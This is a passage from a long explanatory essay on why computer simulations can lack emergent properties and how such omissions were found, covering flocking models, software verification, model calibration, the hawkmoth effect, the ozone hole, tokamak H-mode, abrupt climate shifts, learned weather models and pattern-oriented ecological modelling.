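Even simulations of the original Vicsek model have not reached its final behaviour. Duan, Chaté and colleagues ran the model for up to a hundred million steps in *Coexistence phase of the two-dimensional Vicsek model* (2026) and found new patterns, including lanes of bands travelling in opposite directions. Most of these patterns became unstable in larger boxes. A companion paper, *Phase Diagram of the Two-Dimensional Vicsek Model*, revises the map of which behaviour occurs at each density and noise level.

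Duan and colleagues also tested whether the familiar bands would last. They inserted a small group flying against the rest into a simulated flock of nearly 300 million birds. The group grew at a steady rate and destroyed the order around it. Such a group could form by chance, but so rarely that in most conditions it would not appear in any feasible run. Duan and colleagues conclude that a large enough flock in this state must eventually become a disordered mass of bands moving in different directions. For some of the patterns, they think hundreds of millions of birds are probably still too few to show the final behaviour.

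But a real flock of starlings is finite, with thousands or sometimes hundreds of thousands of birds. If a simulation of 2,000 birds shows no bands, that may be the right answer for a flock of that size. Finite-size effects, differences due to size alone, mislead modellers only when the simulation is much smaller than the system it represents. Simulations of a glass of water, which has more than 10²⁴ molecules, are nearly always much smaller than the real thing, but simulations of a flock need not be.

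### Can modellers tell in advance?

Simulations can capture emergent properties to some extent. Ginelli lists the features that determine how a very large flock behaves, including whether the birds interact only locally, what kind of order they form and which quantities are conserved. Giving the birds a short-range repulsion or slightly different speeds changes nothing important. But the birds in Vicsek's model can gain or lose momentum freely, as if crawling over a surface, whereas bacteria swimming in a fluid transfer momentum to it. A model of these bacteria that ignores this transfer can go wrong however large it is.

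A rough model is also more likely to reproduce a property that very different systems share. Xenon, water and manganese fluoride have the same critical exponent, so it can't depend on the details of their atoms. Few liquids have a density maximum, which suggests that water's depends on something particular to water. A model needs to be especially accurate when two large effects nearly cancel, as they do in water near 4 °C, because a small error in either can remove the property.

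Theory can sometimes predict how large a simulation has to be. Martin and colleagues' formula gave the right order of magnitude when they tested it against simulations of the equations behind it. But using it requires already knowing that the tendency to align depends on density, and by how much. In the accepted theory of flocks with territories, there was no such dependence. Relying on universality can mislead in the same way. It would have justified using a crude model to calculate the exponent of a smooth onset, but the onset looked smooth only because the simulated boxes were small.

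Modellers who can't settle the matter by theory can add detail, enlarge the system or remove a component, and see whether the result changes. An unchanged result is reassuring but not conclusive. For example, someone who doubled the width of Vicsek's box from 32 to 64 would have seen a smooth onset at both widths.

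## Can checking the code and fitting the data prove that nothing is missing?

Checking the code and fitting the data can't prove that a simulation has nothing missing. Verification checks whether a program does what its makers specified, and they can't specify a property they don't know about. Validation compares the output with measurements, but several models can fit the same measurements, including some that leave out an important interaction.

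### More paths than anyone can test

A program takes different paths through its instructions depending on its data. A simulation of a lake, for example, may run one set of instructions if a patch of water is below freezing and another if it isn't. One such branch gives two possible paths, and each additional branch doubles the number. Ten branches give 1,024 paths, twenty give about a million, and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

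Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, estimate that software has about one branch for every ten lines, so a program of 1,000 lines has about 10³⁰ paths. Testing them all at one path per second would take roughly three trillion times the age of the universe, and almost all scientific programs are more than fifty times as long. Even if the tests were automated and the only delay in each were the time light takes to travel one metre, the job would take about ten thousand times the age of the universe.

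A tester can check a very small program on every possible input. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on nine cells, so the code that applies Conway's rule has only 2⁹ = 512 combinations to check. But a program that also stores the pattern, handles the edges of the grid and skips empty regions has far more than 512 paths.

When there are too many cases to check, people usually test a sample. A hundred readings, for example, may be enough to show how far off a thermometer typically is. Symons and Horner argue that we can't rely on sampling for software, because correct results on some paths through the code are little evidence that the others are correct. If a faulty line runs only when the lake freezes to the bottom, testers can't detect it from the results of any other runs, however many they try.

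Testing can find many faults without running every path through a program. If a hundred branches are independent, two well-chosen runs can take every branch both ways, and many faults depend on only one or two conditions. Testers can also sample inputs at random. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs all give correct results, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the program fails on fewer than one in a thousand inputs of the same kind. But the tester needs to know the correct results, and people often run a simulation because they don't know them. People also use simulations to explore unfamiliar conditions, where the inputs are no longer of the kind tested.

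In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) tried to prove that no method can verify every program in finite time. Rice's theorem already implies that no algorithm can, but they wanted a proof that didn't depend on the halting problem, which engineers might dismiss as a special case.

Symons and Horner's proof concerns specifications, which are exact statements of what a program must do. Nearly all scientific software needs arithmetic. A finite list of axioms for arithmetic fits infinitely many mathematical structures, only one of which is the ordinary whole numbers. Symons and Horner require a verifier to match each of these structures with one that fits the program. If every match takes at least some minimum time, the verifier never finishes.

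A reviewer objected that engineers don't have these other structures in mind when they ask for arithmetic. Symons and Horner replied that nothing prevents a specification from covering them. A more serious problem is that they assume each structure needs a separate check, when a single proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b), so the sum of two even numbers is always even. Their new proof is therefore doubtful, but its conclusion about algorithms still follows from Turing's and Rice's theorems.

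### What a proof about a program covers

In much the same way, engineers who use formal verification avoid having to test every path. They state a property exactly, prove that the program has it, and have a computer check the proof. Suppose a program starts with a total of zero and adds either 1 or 2 at each of a hundred branches. It has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but the total must end up between 100 and 200, because every branch adds at least 1 and at most 2.

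Imbert and Ardourel (2022), in *Formal Verification, Scientific Code, and the Epistemological Heterogeneity of Computational Science*, describe several uses of formal methods. Airbus proved that the 132,000-line main flight-control program of its A340 airliner has no runtime errors, which are faults such as division by zero that occur while a program runs. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which simulates storm surges on a mesh of more than a million elements, used formal methods to check that the mesh never narrows to zero width and that its cells change correctly from dry to wet.

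When Imbert and Ardourel wrote, formal verification was too slow and specialised for most scientists. It also requires people to know in advance exactly what a program should do, but researchers often write programs to explore problems they don't yet understand. Imbert and Ardourel thought formal verification was unlikely to become standard in science unless it became much easier to use.

Proving code correct soon became much cheaper. In *Prediction*, published in December 2025, the computer scientist Kleppmann expected AI to bring down the cost, because a language model's mistakes in a proof do no harm. A small proof-checking program rejects the invalid proof, and the model tries again.

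Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how the company's language model, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Formal verification had previously taken experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this project took a few weeks. The proofs show that 239 test programs built from these libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

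A program can have all these properties and still give wrong answers. A stronger proof could show that the program solves its equations to within a tiny error, but it would not reveal that the bridge model leaves out twisting. Symons and Horner define a software error as a failure to meet the specification, so a property's absence from the program is not an error if the specification also omits it.

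A proof can rule out omissions if the specification defines the thing being simulated, as Conway's rule defines the Game of Life. For a bridge or a starling, modellers have to write the specification from what they know. Imbert and Ardourel point out that no formal method can show whether that specification matches what the modellers wanted to describe.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the programmer Keles (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary software. Formal proofs about a program need no outside review, but people still have to check the definitions and the description of the machine that runs the program. Even carefully reviewed systems with such proofs, including the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating system kernel, have had bugs.

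The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, failed because its software relied on an assumption that held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. The guidance software had to convert a number into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number was too large, the software shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, whose flight path could not produce such a large value. Even a correct proof that the conversion was safe on Ariane 4 would not have prevented the failure, because the proof would have depended on Ariane 4's flight path.

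### Different models, same measurements

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant proving that the model is true, not checking its code. They accepted that people can prove things about a model's mathematical components, because those are closed systems where every symbol has a fixed meaning and nothing outside can interfere. But a natural system is open, and modellers never know all its properties or everything that affects it.

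A model of groundwater, for example, needs to include how easily water passes through the rock at every point. Geologists can measure this only at a limited number of places. Drilling enough holes to measure it everywhere could change how the water flows.

A good match with the data doesn't fill these gaps, because a model can match the data even if the model or its inputs are wrong. Suppose rain soaks steadily into the ground and the water drains through the rock to a river. In the simplest models, the water level in each well depends only on the ratio of how much rain soaks in to how easily the rock lets water through. If both double, the well levels stay the same, but the water flows twice as fast and pollution reaches the river in half the time. A modeller who had only the well levels could not tell which version was right.

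Modellers often hold back some of their data, adjust the model to fit the rest, and then test it on what they held back. Oreskes and colleagues say that the model usually fails this test, so the modellers adjust it again and the test becomes part of the calibration. They also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' forecasts with what later happened. None of the models had made accurate predictions, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate a change in it.

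Oreskes and colleagues prefer to say that observations "confirm" a model, and confirmation is a matter of degree. The more observations agree with the model, and the more varied they are, the more likely the ideas behind the model are to be sound.

Much of this argument applies to all of science, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, since nobody can prove a general claim about nature with certainty, so it is no special reason to distrust simulations. The argument also depends on a demanding idea of validation. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some ecologists considered validation essential while others considered it impossible, partly because they disagreed about what the word meant.

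Engineers usually ask only whether a model is good enough for a stated purpose, and the philosopher Wendy Parker has defended this standard for science too. A bridge model that leaves out twisting may still predict well enough how far the deck sags under traffic. For that purpose, nobody needs to prove that the model is true or complete.

Oreskes and colleagues considered this reply in the case of Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. Its planners said that a model needed only to be adequate for its purpose, which here was complying with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate.

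The reply seems right about what most models are for, but it helps with omissions only if people already know which properties matter. The water model from Morawietz and colleagues that had nearly the right melting point but no density maximum might be adequate for studying melting, but not for studying how lakes freeze. A modeller who had never heard of the density maximum could easily have judged the model adequate for both.

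### A machine without friction

Fitting a model to data can also hide an omission. In 2001, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published a method of calibration that allows for faults in the model itself. The equation behind it, which *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) gives in a similar form, is

observation = model + discrepancy + noise

or, in symbols,

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

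Here x is the input, η(x, θ) is the model's output, θ is the parameter to be adjusted, and ε is random measurement error. The discrepancy δ(x) is the gap between the model and reality that remains even at the best value of θ. Modellers don't know δ(x), but they can assume that it varies smoothly with x and estimate it together with θ.

In 2014, Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan used an imaginary "simple machine" to show what can happen if modellers leave δ(x) out. Someone puts in an effort x, and the machine does some work. Without friction it would do 0.65x, but friction takes a growing share as the effort increases, so the real work is

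0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The modellers leave out friction. Their model is θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency without friction, so the true value of θ is 0.65.

Suppose they make 11 measurements at efforts spread evenly from 0.2 to 4, each with a typical random error of 0.01. The best-fitting θ is about 0.563, with an uncertainty of about 0.0012. With 61 measurements over the same range, it is about 0.565, with an uncertainty of about 0.0005. The estimate has hardly moved, but the modellers are now more than twice as confident in it. The true value was about 70 times the uncertainty away from the first estimate, and it is nearly 160 times the new, smaller uncertainty away from the second.

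This happens because the calculated uncertainty covers only the random errors, which largely cancel. It doesn't cover friction, which lowers every measurement but is missing from the model. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that calibration without a discrepancy term adjusts the parameters to make the model fit even if its structure is wrong, which often biases them.

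| Effort | Real work | Fitted model (θ = 0.565) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 5.65 |

The fitted model is fairly close within the measured range, but at an effort of 10 it is 30 per cent too high. A careful modeller would notice a problem at lower efforts, because the model is too low below an effort of about 3 and too high above it. At an effort of 4, the gap is about nine times the random error in a measurement. But this pattern could be very hard to see if the measurements were much noisier or the model had more adjustable parameters.

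Including δ(x) makes the modellers less overconfident, but they still don't know the efficiency. At an effort of 4, they could explain the real work of 2.17 with an efficiency of 0.65 and a discrepancy of −0.43, or with an efficiency of 0.565 and a discrepancy of −0.09. The same is true at every other effort, so they can't choose between the two explanations from the data alone. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that the method can give unreasonable values for the parameters, though its predictions are more robust.

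Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan got close to 0.65 only by adding information about the discrepancy, for example that it is zero at zero effort and hardly grows at first. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) points out that such information is not easy to obtain and proposes weaker assumptions, such as that the discrepancy averages zero over some range of efforts. Over the full range from 0.2 to 4, this assumption gives an efficiency of about 0.57. As the range shrinks towards the lightest efforts, the estimate rises towards 0.64, because friction matters least there. But a modeller who knows that the lightest efforts are the most trustworthy probably already suspects friction.

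Friction would also heat the machine. A discrepancy term can correct the model's figures for work, but the model would still not include temperature, so it could never show the machine overheating.

### The hawkmoth effect

The simple machine's error at one effort has no influence on its error at the next. Most simulations feed the result of each step into the following one, and a small error in the rule can then grow. Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and two colleagues illustrated this in 2014 with an imaginary pond of fish. If x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, the model gives next year's population as

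4x(1 − x)

while the true rule has a slightly different structure:

3.92x(1 − x) + 0.32x²(1 − x)²

After one year from the same starting population, the two rules differ by at most 0.005, which is too small to detect in a single year's measurement with an error of 0.01. If both start at exactly 0.3, the model gives 0.09 after five years and the true rule gives 0.10. After eleven years, the model gives 0.17 and the true rule gives 0.91.

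Small errors in the starting population grow in a similar way, which is called the butterfly effect. Forecasters allow for it by running a model from many slightly different starting states and turning the results into probabilities. Frigg and colleagues argued that these probabilities can be badly wrong if the rule is wrong, because every run uses the same rule. In their example, someone who took bets on the fish at odds based on the model would soon go bankrupt. They called this sensitivity to small errors in a model's structure the hawkmoth effect. Frigg and Smith also used the argument to criticise detailed local projections of Britain's climate late this century, though they did not dispute that human activity is warming the planet.

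In 2019, Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg replied that nobody had shown the effect to be common. In a chaotic system, almost any small error in the starting state soon grows large. To establish a comparable hawkmoth effect, one would have to show that most small changes to a model's rule quickly ruin its forecasts.

The theorems that supporters of the hawkmoth effect had cited don't show this. They concern structural stability, which a system has if every sufficiently similar rule produces the same overall pattern of behaviour. A system lacks it if even a few of the similar rules produce a different pattern, and the difference may be slight or take a very long time to matter. Nabergall and colleagues also questioned how to measure how similar two rules are, since a change that is small by one measure may be large by another.

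They are right that one pond can't show how common the effect is. But it does show that a model can closely match reality from one year to the next and still fail at long-range forecasting, even if it starts from exactly the right state.

How much the omission matters also depends on what people want to know. The model is useless for predicting the eleventh year, but its long-run average population is 0.5, within 1 per cent of the average of about 0.498 under the true rule. A different omission, such as a disease that breaks out only when the pond is nearly full, could have made the average wrong too, and data from years with fewer fish would have given no sign of it.

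## How have scientists discovered that their models lacked an emergent property?

Scientists usually saw the property in the real system first. That is how they learned of the Antarctic ozone hole, a sudden improvement in the confinement of fusion plasmas, and the abrupt climate shifts of the last ice age, none of which their models had led them to expect. In one exception, researchers found what a weather model lacked by comparing it with other models.

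### The ozone hole

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies 10 to 50 km above the ground, where it absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine at these heights. The models that followed included the reactions by which chlorine destroys ozone:

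Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reactions leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can destroy one ozone molecule after another. Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, explains why the models still predicted little harm. Most of the chlorine ends up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't destroy ozone, and the rest does the most damage about 40 km up, well above most of the ozone. Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014), in *The Antarctic ozone hole*, cite a 1982 evaluation by the US National Academy of Sciences, which estimated a global ozone loss of 5 to 9 per cent after a hundred years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate.

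In 1985, researchers at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their Halley station had already fallen by about 30 per cent. The loss occurred only in spring and in the lower stratosphere, where no study had predicted any sensitivity to chlorine. In their paper, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin complained that people often accepted one-dimensional models for 30° N as estimates for the whole globe.

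The models lacked a set of reactions that happen on the surfaces of cloud particles. In winter, a ring of strong winds isolates the air over Antarctica, and at a height of 20 km the temperature stays below −80 °C from mid-May to mid-October. Thin clouds form there, and on their particles the two harmless compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂

When the sun returns in spring, even weak light splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms. These atoms destroy ozone through another cycle, in which two ClO molecules combine and which doesn't need loose oxygen atoms. According to Douglass and colleagues, 1 to 2 per cent of the ozone disappears each day from late August, and by early October almost none is left at altitudes between about 16 and 20 km.

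The Antarctic ozone hole is an emergent property because chlorine, cold, clouds and sunlight produce it only in combination. The Arctic has about as much chlorine but milder winters, and as of 2014 nobody had seen ozone there fall as low as it routinely does over Antarctica.

Scientists knew about most of the causes of the ozone hole before they discovered it. Robert Falcon Scott described a polar stratospheric cloud in his diary in 1911, and satellites had mapped these clouds by 1982. In the late 1970s, the atmospheric scientist John Noxon found that nitrogen dioxide dropped steeply towards the poles, which nobody could explain. The same cloud chemistry causes both the drop and the hole, and Solomon thinks people might have predicted the hole if they had understood the drop better.

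Scientists took about two years to explain the ozone hole. In 1986, Solomon, Garcia and colleagues proposed the reactions on cloud particles in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*. Other researchers suggested that rising air was bringing ozone-poor air up from below, or that the active sun of the early 1980s had produced extra nitrogen oxides. Measurements ruled out both ideas by showing that the air over Antarctica was sinking and contained unusually little nitrogen oxide. Flights into the hole in 1987 provided firm evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone.

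### Did software throw the ozone hole away?

NASA's software kept low ozone readings but flagged anything under 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong. (A hundred Dobson units is enough ozone to form a layer 1 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure.) Nobody had reliably measured a value under 180 before 1983. According to a popular story, the software discarded the low readings, and NASA would otherwise have discovered the hole first. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim investigated the story and, in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), printed a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, who called it a myth.

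*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives the fullest account from inside NASA. Processing ran about nine months late, so the team didn't reach the October 1983 data until June 1984. They noticed the flags within hours and first suspected the instrument. After ruling that out, they looked for a measurement from the ground. The only one available, from the South Pole, was about 300 units, while the satellite's was below 180. The South Pole figure was wrong because the observers had used the wrong wavelengths. The station's data for October 1984 did agree with the satellite, and that December the team submitted a summary to a conference scheduled for August 1985. Farman's paper came out in May, before the conference took place.

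Joseph Farman was more critical of NASA. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), he says that the software was flagging most of one October's data and nobody was looking. The NASA scientists are not neutral witnesses, but the summary they submitted in December 1984 supports their account. Schmidt blames poor communication more than software. In October 1983, Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin asked NASA by letter whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley, but the letter went to a centre that didn't handle the satellite data.

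Still, the story is partly true. To turn ultraviolet readings into amounts of ozone, the software compared them with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which contained between 200 and 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably calculate amounts far below that range. So the measurements that might have exposed the omission depended on a model that also made no allowance for an ozone hole.

Models can now simulate the ozone hole well enough for people to ask what would have happened without the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs. Douglass and colleagues describe one simulation in which CFC use grows by 3 per cent a year and heavy ozone loss covers the whole globe by 2060. In 2026, the real hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

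Even then, the models lacked another surface reaction, and scientists again learned of it from measurements. After the Australian wildfires of 2020, hydrogen chloride levels fell unexpectedly at middle latitudes, far from the polar clouds. Solomon, Stone and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Chlorine activation and enhanced ozone depletion induced by wildfire aerosol* that smoke particles take up hydrogen chloride and set off similar reactions in much warmer air. According to MIT News, adding this process to a model produced a 5 per cent loss of ozone at those latitudes.

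### A plasma that suddenly held its heat

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from its nuclei. Its designers want the heat to stay in. They measure this by the confinement time

τ = W / P

where W is the energy stored in the plasma and P is the power needed to maintain it. A plasma that holds 100 kilojoules and needs 2 megawatts has a confinement time of a twentieth of a second.

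Around 1980, physicists found that the more they heated a plasma, the faster it lost heat. In a formula that Robert Goldston fitted to data from several tokamaks in 1984, the energy confinement time (stored energy divided by heating power) falls as one over the square root of the heating power, so quadrupling the power only doubles the stored energy. Turbulence causes most of the heat loss, and nobody could calculate it from the motions of the particles. Programs that simulated a whole discharge used heat-loss formulas adjusted to match earlier discharges, so they predicted that new discharges would lose heat in the same way.

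In 1982, Fritz Wagner and colleagues were heating plasmas with beams of fast atoms in ASDEX, a tokamak at Garching, near Munich. When the beams delivered more than about 1.9 megawatts, some plasmas jumped to a state with roughly twice the confinement time. No theory had predicted this state, which physicists now call the high-confinement mode, or H-mode.

The models lacked an interaction between the turbulence and the flow of the plasma near its edge. Turbulent eddies carry heat outwards. If neighbouring layers of plasma flow at different speeds, they stretch the eddies and tear them apart, so less heat escapes. The pressure then drops more steeply across the edge, which strengthens the electric field there, and the stronger field further increases the difference in speed. This feedback can switch the plasma from one state to the other almost instantly. Theorists worked out the main elements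 of this feedback in the late 1980s, and around 1990 researchers at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego measured the change in the electric field.

Fixing the models took 16 or 35 years from Wagner's discovery in 1982, depending on what counts as a fix. In 1998, Barrett Rogers, James Drake and Andreas Zeiler saw a barrier to heat form by itself in a simulation that treated a small piece of the plasma's edge as a fluid. In 2017, C. S. Chang, Seung-Hoe Ku and colleagues reported the first such barrier in a simulation that followed the plasma's particles in a realistic edge geometry.

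The 2017 simulation covered only a fraction of a millisecond and left out fluctuations in the magnetic field, and the researchers forced the transition by heating the edge very strongly. Planners of the international reactor ITER have relied on a fitted formula to estimate how much power it will need to reach H-mode. Yves Martin and colleagues fitted the formula in 2008 to measurements from many tokamaks. Earlier fitted formulas had not predicted H-mode before its discovery in 1982, and this one could also fail to predict a change that appears only in a larger machine.

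### Climate models that were too stable

Ice cores show that Greenland warmed suddenly about 25 times during the last ice age, by between about 5 and 16 °C each time and often within a few decades. These warmings are called Dansgaard–Oeschger events. In *Built for stability* (2011), the climate scientist Paul Valdes argued that people had hardly tested the most advanced climate models against changes of this kind. He discussed four abrupt shifts from the past 55 million years. Models could not reproduce the climate that preceded two of them, and needed an unrealistically strong push to produce the other two. Valdes suspected that the models used for forecasts were too stable.

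In 2014, Richard Peltier and Guido Vettoretti reported that a standard climate model produced the sudden warmings without any new parts when they gave it ice-age conditions and ran it for thousands of years. In their simulation, the Atlantic current that carries warm water north weakens, and sea ice spreads. Salt builds up further south until the current restarts, the ice retreats and Greenland warms abruptly. One such cycle takes over a thousand years, but modellers often stopped their projections of future climate at 2100.

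In 2023, Irene Malmierca-Vallet, Louise Sime and colleagues reviewed several models that behave like this. Other models do not, and the swings tend to appear only at certain carbon dioxide levels and ice sheet sizes. A model may therefore have the right equations for these warmings but never show one under the conditions people usually simulate.

Until roughly 5,500 years ago, much of the Sahara was grassland with lakes. Scientists know how the Earth's orbit differed then, but models given that orbit produced too little rain. They seem to have failed because modellers normally adjust their settings to match today's climate, in which the Sahara is dry. In 2021, Peter Hopcroft and Paul Valdes adjusted one model's treatment of rain clouds and vegetation to match both the present and the wetter past. The adjusted model produced a green Sahara and a threshold beyond which the region dried out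 quickly.

Scientists don't yet know whether current models are still too stable, particularly for the Atlantic current. Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that the current weakened but did not collapse in 34 models under extreme warming or large additions of fresh water. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continued well past 2100 and found that, under high emissions, the current's northern branch eventually almost shut down in every model. The two groups defined collapse differently, so their results don't flatly contradict each other, but the second study again shows how much the length of a run matters. Sjoerd Terpstra and colleagues, also in 2025, found abrupt shifts in most of the latest generation of models, though the models often disagreed about where. This suggests that the models can produce abrupt shifts, but not that they produce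 the right ones.

### A forecast without the butterfly effect

In 2023, Kaifeng Bi and colleagues at Huawei published Pangu-Weather, a weather-forecasting neural network trained on 39 years of data. It contained no equations for the motion of air, yet it beat one of the world's best physics-based forecasting systems on many measures.

A few months later, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether it had the butterfly effect. By this they meant something stronger than the sensitivity of the fish pond to its starting population. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days, whatever their size. Each time forecasters halve the error in their starting data, they gain two more days, and they can repeat this without end. But in the atmosphere the smallest disturbances grow fastest, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969. If an error takes two days to spread from medium-sized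 weather systems to large ones, it might take one day to reach the medium size from a smaller one, half a day to reach that from one smaller still, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 days

so even a nearly perfect starting state would gain the forecasters only a few days.

Selz and Craig started pairs of forecasts from slightly different states. When the differences were as large as the uncertainty in today's weather data, Pangu-Weather behaved much like a physics-based model. When the differences were far smaller, they grew very quickly at first in the physics-based model but not in Pangu-Weather. If Pangu-Weather's results were right, people could forecast the weather as far ahead as they liked by measuring it accurately enough.

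Ordinary checks on the forecasts had not revealed this fault, because they all start from today's data, whose errors are too large for the difference to matter. Huawei's training method probably contributed to it. Training rewarded small average errors, which discourages sharp detail. If a storm is equally likely to make the wind at some place +1 or −1, a forecast of +1 has an average squared error of 2, while a forecast of 0 has an error of only 1, even though the wind won't be 0. The training data also had a grid spacing of about 30 km, too coarse to show a single thunderstorm, and much of the fastest growth happens in thunderstorms.

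Pangu-Weather is now several generations old. In July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using a learned model that makes many forecasts at once, and Google's WeatherNext 2 followed that November. Both add random numbers during the calculation, and their makers trained them to get the range of outcomes right as well as the average. This largely removes the blurring. But a realistic spread may come from the added randomness, so it doesn't show that a tiny disturbance in the starting state would grow at the right rate.

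The omission can mislead people who use such models for science. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The improved forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days, which Vonich and Hakim took as a challenge to the traditional forecasting limit of about two weeks. They may be right about the atmosphere, but a model without the butterfly effect would give the same result even if they were wrong.

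### What the cases have in common

| Missing property | Where the omission lay | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole | Reactions between the parts | Measurements in Antarctica |
| H-mode | An interaction left out of the simplified models; the full calculation was too big | An experiment |
| Ice-age warmings | Background conditions and length of run | Greenland ice cores |
| Green Sahara | Fitting to today's climate alone | Traces of ancient lakes and plants |
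| Butterfly effect | The training target and the coarse data | Theory and physics-based models |

These labels are rough. With enough computing power, physicists in 1982 could have simulated H-mode from laws they already knew, so one could equally blame its absence from their models on insufficient resolution. The labels fit the water and flock simulations better, since the water models left out an interaction (van der Waals forces) and the flocks were in boxes that were too small.

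The missing butterfly effect was the only one of these faults discovered without observing the real system. Observation could hardly have revealed it, because nobody can run the same week of weather twice with one tiny change. Selz and Craig could find the fault because they already knew what to look for and had another kind of model that reproduced the effect. Comparing the ozone models of 1982 with one another would not have revealed their fault, since they all lacked the same reactions. The closest thing to an early warning about ozone was Noxon's measurements, which were also observations of the real system.

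These cases include only the omissions that somebody found, so they can't show that missing properties are always found eventually. Nearly all of these omissions were large, and they affected something that people were already measuring or could reconstruct from ice and mud. Ozone fell by almost a third above an instrument that the British had kept running since the 1950s. At ASDEX, the missing property affected the plasma's stored energy, which the team was trying to raise.

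The ozone hole also had several discoverers. Shigeru Chubachi had reported low values from Japan's Syowa station in 1984, and the NASA team had its own data, so Schmidt is probably right that the news would have come out soon even without Farman. When independent groups keep finding the same omission, usually few others of that kind remain to be found. But all three groups were measuring ozone, so we can't infer from their agreement how many omissions affect things that nobody measures.

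## Which tests can reveal a missing property?

Several tests can reveal a missing property, but each detects only some kinds of omission. The most useful test is probably to compare a simulation with facts about the whole system that the modellers did not use to build it. Ecologists have developed this test into a strategy called pattern-oriented modelling, which Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) presented in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*.

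Without people, beech forest would cover large areas of central Europe, but very little natural beech forest survives. Ecologists therefore built a model of one, called BEFORE, which is described in *Individual-based Modeling and Ecology* (Grimm and Railsback, 2005). They started from two patterns in the surviving remnants. An old beech forest is a mosaic of small patches, on average 0.3 hectares each, at different stages of development. Each patch also cycles through three stages that differ in vertical structure. In one, a closed canopy leaves almost nothing growing underneath. A model needs small ground cells to show the mosaic and layers of height to show the stages, so the ecologists used these patterns to decide how much detail to include. For the rest, they used foresters' rules about how a tree's growth and risk of death depend on its surroundings.

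BEFORE reproduced both patterns, which is weak evidence because its makers had designed it to. It also predicted the ages of the canopy trees, how those ages varied across the forest, and where the very old and large trees stood. These predictions all agreed well with observations, even though nobody had considered any of these features while building or testing the model. When the ecologists later added rules to track dead wood, the model got its amount and distribution about right too. A model adjusted to fit one pattern will usually fail to reproduce an unrelated one, unless it contains whatever produces both.

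A model of the field vole, a small rodent, failed in this way. Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012), in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, adjusted it until it closely matched the ages and sexes of voles trapped in Finland in 1968. With the same settings, the model gave completely unacceptable numbers of voles for other habitats. The main fault was in the death rate of voles on the move. Among other changes, Topping and colleagues gave each vole an extra risk of dying whenever it moved to a new territory. They had also represented the Finnish site as a plain block of good habitat, so they redrew it using Google Earth and tourist descriptions of its old woods and orchards. After about 48,000 runs, the model's vole densities were on average within a factor of about 1.5 of the real ones.

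By then, Topping and colleagues had used all their patterns for fitting, so a good match was no longer an independent test. The one remaining check was to compare the values the computer had chosen for territory size and age of first breeding with those field biologists had measured. Most were close.

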